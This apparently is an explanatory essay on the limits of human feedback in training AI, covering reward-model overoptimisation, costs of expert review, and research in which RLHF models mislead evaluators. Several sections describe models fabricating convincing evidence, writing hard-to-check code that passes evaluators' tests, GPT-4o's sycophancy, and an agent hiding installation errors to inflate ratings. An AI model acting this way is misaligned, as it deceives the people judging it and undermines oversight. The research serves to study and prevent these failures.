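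A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an AI generates plans and keeps the one with the highest rating, where

rating = true value + error

In a simple example, half of all plans have a true value of 0, a quarter have 1, an eighth have 2 and so on, for an average of 1. A plan's rating is its true value plus an error, which follows the same pattern and doesn't depend on the true value. A plan rated 10 may be worth 10 with no error, 9 with an error of 1, and so on down to 0 with an error of 10. All 11 combinations are equally likely, so the plan is worth 5 on average. Choosing from more plans raises the winner's rating, and its true value rises by half as much on average.

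Suppose only the error changes, so that the chance of an error of at least x is 1/(x + 1)². Three quarters of plans now have no error, and the average error falls from 1 to about 0.64. The ratings look more accurate, but 1 plan in 441 has an error of at least 20, compared with about 1 in a million under the first pattern.

| Number of plans | First pattern: median winning rating | First pattern: winner's average true value | Second pattern: median winning rating | Second pattern: winner's average true value |
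|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 9 | 4.8 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 6.6 | 38 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 8.4 | 120 | 1.1 |

With 10 plans to choose from, the two kinds of error do equal harm. With 10,000, the second kind removes almost all the benefit of choosing over picking a plan blindly, which is worth 1. This is because a true value is half as likely to be 100 as 99, whereas an error of the second kind is nearly as likely to be 100 as 99. An extremely high rating therefore almost always comes from an extreme error.

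Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number t,

e^(tx) × P(error > x)

grows without limit as x increases. This means that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The second pattern above is heavy-tailed and the first is light-tailed. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, then weakening the brake in RLHF can raise the true value as far as one likes. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high ratings while being no more useful than the model they started from.

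Even if evaluators' errors are light-tailed, optimising hard for their judgement can fail when those errors depend on a plan's true value. Suppose evaluators judge very good and very bad plans correctly but make large errors about mediocre ones. A wide enough search will then return almost nothing but overrated mediocre plans, and widening it further will not improve the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably depend on the true value.

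They also tested two publicly available reward models. Scores for tens of thousands of texts mostly looked light-tailed, and a search for strings with extreme scores found nothing dramatic. A policy that used the best string found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward while moving a long way from its starting model. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but they estimated that there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, far too many to search.

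Capping the rating also rules out heavy tails, since no answer can score above the cap. But an excellent plan and a plan that only looks excellent may then both get the top rating. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can itself introduce errors. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so these OpenAI researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised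 a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Two formulas fitted the results:

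best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 with best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. The small reward model's own score would keep rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

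Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less steeply. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both sizes of language model that the researchers tried.

Gao and colleagues think two problems shape the curve. First, selection partly favours answers that the reward model overrates by chance, as in the first pattern above. This makes the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but would never by itself make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

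In these experiments the gold model was right by definition, so the results show the effects of a network predicting a judge imperfectly but don't cover errors by the judge. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and cite the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object as an example of the problem they left out.

Later work has extended the result in two directions. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the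 average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of a random batch improves very slowly as the batch grows. If every answer is relevant, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

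Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The best gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The pattern held even when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. This supports the idea that random errors mostly average out, but the experiments included no systematic errors.

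### When people approve of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human evaluators on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests. The 35 readers included teachers, writers and editors, and the ten programmers were students with experience in Python. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

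For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and another on ratings of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. This imitated the evaluators, who had written two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward matched human judgements almost as well as two people's judgements matched each other.

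| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

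Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. In the second row, the evaluators made more errors after RLHF than they would have by tossing a coin. They were still trying, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs.

The models had become better at the things evaluators check. In the reading task, both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained models' made-up evidence was more convincing and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to follow, so they resorted to running tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One such program from the trained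 model passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from training exploiting flaws in the original reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

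This is much closer to Yudkowsky's claim than the gold-model experiments are, because people themselves made the errors and training made those errors more common. The evidence is limited because the evaluators had only minutes, the models were small, and the programming reward was an imitation of human judgement. But giving the people who supplied the training data more time did not prevent the problem. The ratings behind the second row came from evaluators with no time limit, and that model still misled the people who later had three minutes.

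### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened in a product used by the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

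OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the shift worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

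OpenAI's standard tests before release generally looked good, but none of those that could affect the release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The episode is weaker evidence about cause than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. It does show that a large developer could collect plenty of human approval in training and testing and still release a model that it withdrew within days. It also supports Leike and colleagues, who expect people to notice when a system earns ratings it doesn't deserve, as they did here. OpenAI could reverse the change, but Yudkowsky is concerned with systems capable enough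 that a developer would get no second attempt.

### How much optimisation does a rating have to withstand?

Defenders of human ratings answer that no real system optimises without limit, so the objective only has to remain reliable under the amount of optimisation used in training. The evidence partly supports them. In the gold-model experiments, moderate optimisation improved the true score, and only further optimisation reduced it. RLHF can also produce a good backflip where a handwritten formula produced a clumsy one, so human ratings can withstand more optimisation than some alternatives.

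It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, an ordinary amount of training raised approval without raising accuracy, and someone who looked only at approval would have mistaken this for progress. Developers can stop in time if they have a slower and more reliable check, such as experts who examine a sample of answers without a time limit. Yudkowsky expects no such check for the most important tasks, because an AI that can do what people can't will produce plans whose consequences people can't work out. Leike hopes to get useful safety research from AI before that point. Yudkowsky and Leike disagree about how much valuable work an AI can do while people can still tell whether it deserves its ratings.

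A second defence is to use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting model. In the gold-model experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without it. The penalty also limits the benefit. Under the formula from Aouad and colleagues, a KL divergence of 2 allows an average gain of at most 2σ, and doubling that limit takes a divergence of 8.

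With heavy-tailed errors, even a very strict limit on KL divergence fails. Under the second error pattern above, a policy could produce a plan overrated by at least a million once in every 100,000 attempts. This would raise the average rating by at least 10 while keeping the KL divergence below 0.0002. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such extremes in the reward models they tested, so this is more a risk with future rewards than a known problem with present ones.

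A more ordinary weakness is that the penalty for diverging from the starting model discourages behaviour that is unusual for that model, and a misleading habit may not be unusual. Suppose the starting model makes up evidence in 10% of its answers. Raising this to 60% produces a divergence of about 0.75, roughly the same as picking the best of five answers. The models in the reading task made up evidence before RLHF began, so training only had to make an existing habit more persuasive.

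Developers can also collect new judgements as the policy changes. This clearly helps when the reward model has failed to predict what people would say. In the 2017 experiments, the Pong agent that learned only from early comparisons ended up playing endless rallies, and ratings of its later play could have corrected this. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

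β × d × ln k

to the final gold score. On this formula, ten rounds would put the peak ten times as far from the starting model and make it ten times as high. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to break down if the rounds become too short.

New ratings can't correct a mistake that the evaluators keep making. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, readers accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers given after RLHF, so another round of their ratings would have rewarded the same tricks. Tyre describes this as adverse selection, in which each round discourages the misrepresentations that people catch and reinforces those they miss. The trial before the GPT-4o update also collected new judgements, and they favoured the update. The few testers who had spent longer with the model warned that something seemed wrong.

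## Can a limited number of human judgements cover enough outcomes?

The testers who warned about GPT-4o had spent time with the model, but people can't give that much attention to most of the outcomes in a training run. Suppose a run produces a million outcomes and a person needs ten minutes to judge each one. Judging them all would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Judging 1% would still take about 1,700 hours. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

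Whether judging 1% of a run's million outcomes is enough depends on what the developer wants to find out. If people rate 10,000 randomly chosen outcomes as good or bad, the share they call good will nearly always be within one percentage point of the true share for the whole run. That margin hardly changes if the run produces a billion outcomes instead of a million. Rare disasters are much harder to detect. If 10 of the million outcomes are disastrous, a random 1% has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. If people find no disasters in their 10,000, the full million could plausibly contain up to 300.

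Training needs a score for each outcome, including ones nobody has judged. Developers can train a reward model to extend people's ratings to new cases, or pick the cases whose ratings will improve it the most. They can also split long tasks into parts that people can judge quickly, or have an AI judge predict how people would rate an outcome.

### What expert judgement costs

Ten minutes is probably too low an estimate for judging professional work. In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

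An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, which cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. At $86 each, a million reviews would cost about $86 million. The table compares this with other kinds of judgement.

| Judgement | Time for one | Time for a million | Time for 1% of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two short clips, as in the 2017 experiments | 4 seconds | 0.6 working years | 11 hours |
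| The ten-minute example | 10 minutes | 83 working years | 1,700 hours |
| Reviewing professional work in GDPval | 109 minutes | 908 working years | 18,000 hours |
| Reviewing a NeurIPS paper four times | 12 hours | 6,000 working years | 120,000 hours |

These figures partly support Leike's claim that judging is easier than producing. Reviewing a GDPval task took 27% as long as doing it, a difference of about a factor of four. In Leike's NeurIPS example, the factor was more than 80.

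Review time also limits how much work an AI can save. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

where w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a w of 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but with review and repairs the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast as without it. Later models do better, but even a model that never failed would make the expert at most 3.7 times as fast, as long as the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result. The formula leaves out some of the expert's time, too. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses 220 of these tasks, also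 counts the time that experts spend on setting up the AI, writing prompts and waiting for output.

Finding failures by random checks takes longer as models improve. When other experts examined the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, they marked about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, for example because a diagnosis was wrong. These catastrophic failures made up roughly 2% of all its work, so an expert checking at random would need about 100 hours to find one. If a better model made such a mistake once in 10,000 tasks, finding one would take about 18,000 hours.

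### Waiting for the consequences

Hiring more evaluators speeds up reviewing, but it doesn't make consequences appear sooner. Suppose the effects of some advice take six months to appear, and training needs 20 rounds that each build on the results of the last. The training will take ten years, however many people rate the results. Rewards grounded in measurements require fewer human labels, but the measurements also can't be taken until the effects appear.

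Scientists already face this kind of delay. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

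A backlog can grow quickly when only one stage speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog of untested ideas grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of ideas and the laboratory still tests eight, the backlog grows by twelve a month and the share of ideas tested falls from 80% to 40%. An AI system that learned from the tests would get eight results a month in either case.

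Checking also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and that 46% spend more than a quarter. In mathematics, checking may mean reading a proof, but Gamble (2026) explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in the physical sciences it often means doing the experiment itself.

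The survey relies on scientists' own reports, and it may overrepresent frequent users of AI because it recruited participants through online panels. It also didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. A growing backlog of poor ideas would do little harm to science, although Codreanu suspects that many of them are worth considering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar delay in drug discovery, where AI systems can propose many new molecules but testing them remains slow and expensive.

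Experts could rate hypotheses before anyone tests them, which avoids waiting for results, but the experts have to be recruited. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to evaluate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in their own papers. Thousands took part, which suggests that most of the invitations went unanswered, even though they concerned the scientists' own research.

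### Extending ratings with a reward model

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers used a reward model to train language models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website. Evaluators compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries. During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote a million summaries and the reward model scored every one, so each human comparison supported about 15 automatic scores. This method works only if the new summaries resemble the ones that people compared.

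The researchers hired evaluators through a freelancing website and two labelling companies, gave them paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, evaluators wrote down what they understood from each without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that evaluators might have missed after reading the post. Between 10% and 20% of each evaluator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure how often people agreed.

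Two evaluators judging the same pair agreed 72% of the time. When three judged it, the majority's choice matched the researchers' 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single evaluator. The researchers still usually collected only one judgement per pair, because collecting three would have limited them to a third as many pairs. Leaving out judgements that evaluators were unsure of, or those from evaluators who agreed less with others, did not improve the reward model. When errors are mostly random, many rough judgements train a reward model better than a few careful ones.

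But more thought did change the judgements. The researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the increase may have come from one person persuading another, but some probably came from people noticing what they had missed. A reward model trained on quick, separate judgements learns what people prefer before they discuss the comparisons.

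The reward model generalised well to similar material. Two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, yet the larger reward model agreed with people 66.5% of the time about summaries of news articles, which it had never seen in training, while people agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so ten times as many would add less than 4 points. When the researchers optimised hard against the reward model, people liked the summaries less.

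### Choosing which cases to ask about

A developer can learn more from each judgement by choosing carefully which cases people judge. In the 2017 experiments, several networks predicted which clip a person would prefer, and a program sent people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind got far better results with language models. Their method repeats four steps.

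1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which can form 120 different pairs.
2. A reward model with 100 slightly different output networks predicts which answer the evaluator will choose from each pair.
3. The evaluator compares the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. After every 64 comparisons, a program updates the reward model and the policy.

In one prompt, the task was to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The reward model would learn almost nothing from a comparison of "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because the two answers mean the same thing. The method would instead select a pair such as "positive" and "Neutral.", where the evaluator's choice shows which answer is right.

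With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method performed as well as ordinary RLHF with 200,000. If each comparison took ten minutes, the method would save 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work for one person. Part of the gain came from comparing the policy's latest answers, whereas the ordinary method only compared answers from the starting model. Gao and colleagues had predicted that collecting fresh judgements during training would help. With earlier methods that updated continuously, performance had improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

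Asghari and colleagues also expect that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with the ordinary one. They extrapolated this from experiments with at most 200,000 comparisons, so it is much less certain than the tenfold saving.

These experiments used a reward model in place of human judges. Google had trained the model, which was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, on human feedback, and it both made the choices during training and judged the final answers. The tenfold saving therefore measures how quickly a system can learn what one judge likes. If that judge had a blind spot, a system trained this way would presumably learn to exploit it sooner too.

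Disagreement between networks is also not always a reason to ask a person, because an agent may be unsure about the reward in a situation that no sensible policy would visit. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience and a limited number of reward labels. Its analysis divides the agent's shortfall into a part caused by gaps in the recording, which labels can't fix, and a part caused by uncertainty about rewards. The most useful labels reduce uncertainty about situations that the best policy would visit. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so the proposed method, SURE, favours uncertain situations from which the agent can reach others that currently look valuable. In tests across several domains, SURE needed fewer labels than competing methods to perform strongly.

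Methods like these rely on a reward model being uncertain where it is wrong. But networks trained on the same ratings can all make the same mistake. If every network had learned that a robot hand in front of an object means a successful grasp, they would all give the false grasp a high score, and their agreement would give the program no reason to request a human judgement. ReQueST's queries about outcomes with the highest predicted reward can catch a confident mistake like this, but only if the outcome looks wrong to a person.

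### Judging a long task in parts

Some outcomes take so long to judge that judging even a well-chosen sample takes many hours. A 100,000-word book takes about 6 hours and 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and an evaluator has to read it before judging a summary of it. In 2021 OpenAI's researchers avoided this by training GPT-3 to summarise books in stages. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Evaluators judged one stage at a time and only had to read the text the model had summarised at that stage.

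Suppose the model summarises the book in stages, each time splitting the text into 500-word passages and shortening each passage to a tenth of its length. The book has 200 passages, and their summaries fill 20 new ones. The summaries of those fill two, which the model turns into a final summary of 100 words. To judge one passage, an evaluator reads about 600 words, including two competing summaries, which takes a little under two and a half minutes. Judging all 222 passages would take about nine hours, longer than reading the book, but evaluators save time by judging only some of them. In the time it takes to read one book and give one judgement, an evaluator can judge nearly 170 passages from many different books, and all of these judgements train the same model.

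The researchers tested the result on 40 popular books published in 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. For about 5% of the books, the model's summary was as good as a human one. Most of the model's summaries were clearly worse, and often read like a list of events without a story connecting them.

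The method assumes that if every part is good, the whole will be too. This can fail for a detective novel in which the gardener appears briefly in chapter 2 and turns out in chapter 30 to be the murderer. Someone judging a summary of chapter 2 has no reason to object if it leaves out the gardener. Evaluators at the later stages can't notice the omission either, because they read only the summaries. Small losses also add up. If each stage keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail survives three stages only 73% of the time.

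Similarly, ten sections of a business plan may each look sensible while two of them depend on hiring the same engineer full-time. Dividing a task works best when the parts are largely independent, or when someone also judges some complete results. The readers of the 40 books judged complete summaries, which is how the researchers found that the summaries lacked a story.

### AI judges in place of people

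An AI judge can rate complete outcomes at a speed that no group of people can match. Patwardhan and colleagues tested one on GDPval, using a version of GPT-5 that compared two pieces of work as an expert would. They recorded each verdict as 1 if the judge preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

1 − the difference between them

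so it is 1 if they match, 0 if they are opposite and 0.5 if only one of them is a tie. The AI judge's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, and experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. A judge that tossed a coin would score 50%, so the AI judge got about three quarters of the way from chance to the level of another expert. OpenAI made it available as a cheaper and faster grader but doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts.

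The judge agreed less with experts when it assessed the output of OpenAI's own more capable models, which fits other evidence that language models often favour their own answers. People and AI judges both agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human expert's. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge couldn't grade them reliably, for example because it had no internet access. As a model improved in training, an AI judge would increasingly have to assess work close in quality to an expert's, where its agreement with people was lowest.

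A small number of human judgements can correct an AI judge's overall approval rate. Suppose the judge approves of 80% of a million outcomes, and people then rate a random 10,000 of them. If people approve of only 72%, the developer can lower the estimate for the whole million to about 72%. But the developer still doesn't know which of the approved outcomes are bad, which matters because training rewards outcomes one at a time. The correction also goes out of date once training changes what the policy does.

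The kind of mistake a judge makes can matter more than how often it agrees with people. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that wrongly failing a good run usually leads only to a retry, while wrongly passing a bad one can put a broken agent into use. They had a small language model judge customer-service agents and compared its verdicts with a program's check of what had changed in the database. With a general scoring guide, the judge passed 17.3% of the failed runs, some of which came with a fluent account of success. If an agent failed in 200,000 of a million runs, a judge with this error rate would reward about 35,000 of those failures.

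Quinn and colleagues then had a program repeatedly rewrite the scoring guide to fit a small set of runs with known results. On new runs, the rate fell to 11.5%, a difference of only three runs, and overall agreement with the true results didn't improve significantly. This is weak evidence for the attractive idea of using scarce outcome data to improve the instructions that a judge that is cheap to run follows in all cases.

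### Repeating people's mistakes and adding new ones

All these methods start from human judgements, so they can spread human mistakes. Suppose one evaluator in ten always prefers the more confident of two equally good answers, and the other nine ignore tone. The confident answer wins 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this predicts the evaluators correctly, but training with only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy turns small majorities into large ones. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, a policy that initially gave both answers equally often will give the confident one 88% of the time.

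Presentation affects expert evaluators' preferences too. In GDPval, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its formatting carefully, the squares disappeared, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The experts were right to dislike broken files, but a judge trained on such verdicts will learn that presentation affects the score. A policy can often improve a report's presentation more easily than its contents.

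Reward models and AI judges also make mistakes that people wouldn't. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment with a real robot in which learned reward models gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour and to behaviour that only looked like the task. Human evaluators rejected both. The survey also reports a test of 27 automatic evaluators on 1,117 videos of robots at work. Some of the videos show misleading signs of progress, such as a robot that moves without achieving anything, or one that completes a step and later undoes it.

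The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out good ones. Their scores during an attempt were less reliable, and depended more on how much of the attempt had elapsed than on whether the task was being achieved. If a robot puts a bowl on a plate and then knocks it off, the score should fall, but an evaluator that has learned to associate the end of a video with success may keep raising it. None of the 27 evaluators signalled when the camera view needed to judge success was missing.

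The survey concludes that how accurate an evaluator must be depends on how its scores are used. If a developer uses them to choose the best of five finished attempts, the evaluator only needs to put those five in roughly the right order. Training a policy on the scores over a million attempts requires a more accurate evaluator, because any of those attempts may be scored too highly, and training then makes similar attempts more likely.

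## Can people be given descriptions good enough to judge by?

Human evaluators usually judge an outcome from a description, and the description can go wrong in three ways. In the example of the agent that reorganises a small firm's accounts overnight, the summary may omit a supplier who went unpaid. It may mislead the owner by stating that the agent "processed" every invoice, which the owner takes to mean paid. Or it may be complete and accurate but framed in a way that changes the owner's verdict. An owner who is content to read that 95% of suppliers got their money on time might be alarmed to read that one in 20 did not.

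Adding the missing fact fixes an omission, and checking the summary against the ledger exposes a misleading claim. Neither step helps with framing, because the summary's facts are already complete and correct.

### Training on what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent under partial observability. In their model, the evaluator sees observations o instead of the full sequence of events s. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and rates the average value of the possibilities:

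apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s given o) × G(s)

G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, and B(s given o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to that sequence after seeing observations o. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats the value apparent to the evaluator as the true value. An agent can raise its apparent value by doing better work or by making the evaluator believe that it did, and training reinforces both.

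In the paper's main example, an agent has to install the driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card. The evaluator sees only the log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a few characters added to the command to discard any error messages. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and a working CUDA installation earns 10 more. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more because the user wants to know about errors.

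If the agent hides a failure, the log contains a line about the driver and nothing else. It would look the same if the agent had skipped CUDA. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two explanations equally likely. Skipping CUDA is worth 1 and a hidden failure 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so this log has an apparent value of −2. A failure that shows up in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rating by 2 points while lowering the true value by 1. If installation succeeds half the time, the agent's options have these average values:

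| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the third option. To prevent this by being more suspicious, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure. Skipping CUDA is now the best choice, because it is worth 1 and a normal attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But skipping produces a short log, so the evaluator values it at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows that the agent isn't hiding anything.

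Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their definitions use two averages. The overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, counted as 0 whenever it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. Compared with the best possible policy,

- a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value;
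- a policy shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value.

An example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to a supervisor. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the student could have made better use of the meeting by explaining the work in 15 minutes and spending the rest of the hour on what to do next.

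They also prove that, when each situation always produces the same observation, RLHF can't go wrong without causing at least one of these problems. The main step is short. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the best one. This policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so either its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error must be lower. The first case fits the definition of deceptive inflation, and the second fits the definition of overjustification. The proof extends to methods that train directly on comparisons without a reward model.

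A trusting evaluator can reward an agent for doing nothing. In another example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a mathematics package whose installer writes to the log only if something goes wrong. A working NumPy is worth 5 points. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no message means success, an agent that never attempts the installation gets 4.5 points. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want.

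These evaluators are better than real ones in some ways, since they weigh every possibility and never contradict themselves. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. In another way the model is less favourable to evaluators, because it keeps their beliefs fixed while the agent changes. An evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid its failures, and reasoned perfectly, would give the agent the right score on average. A developer could get closer to this by regularly telling evaluators what audits have found.

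### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

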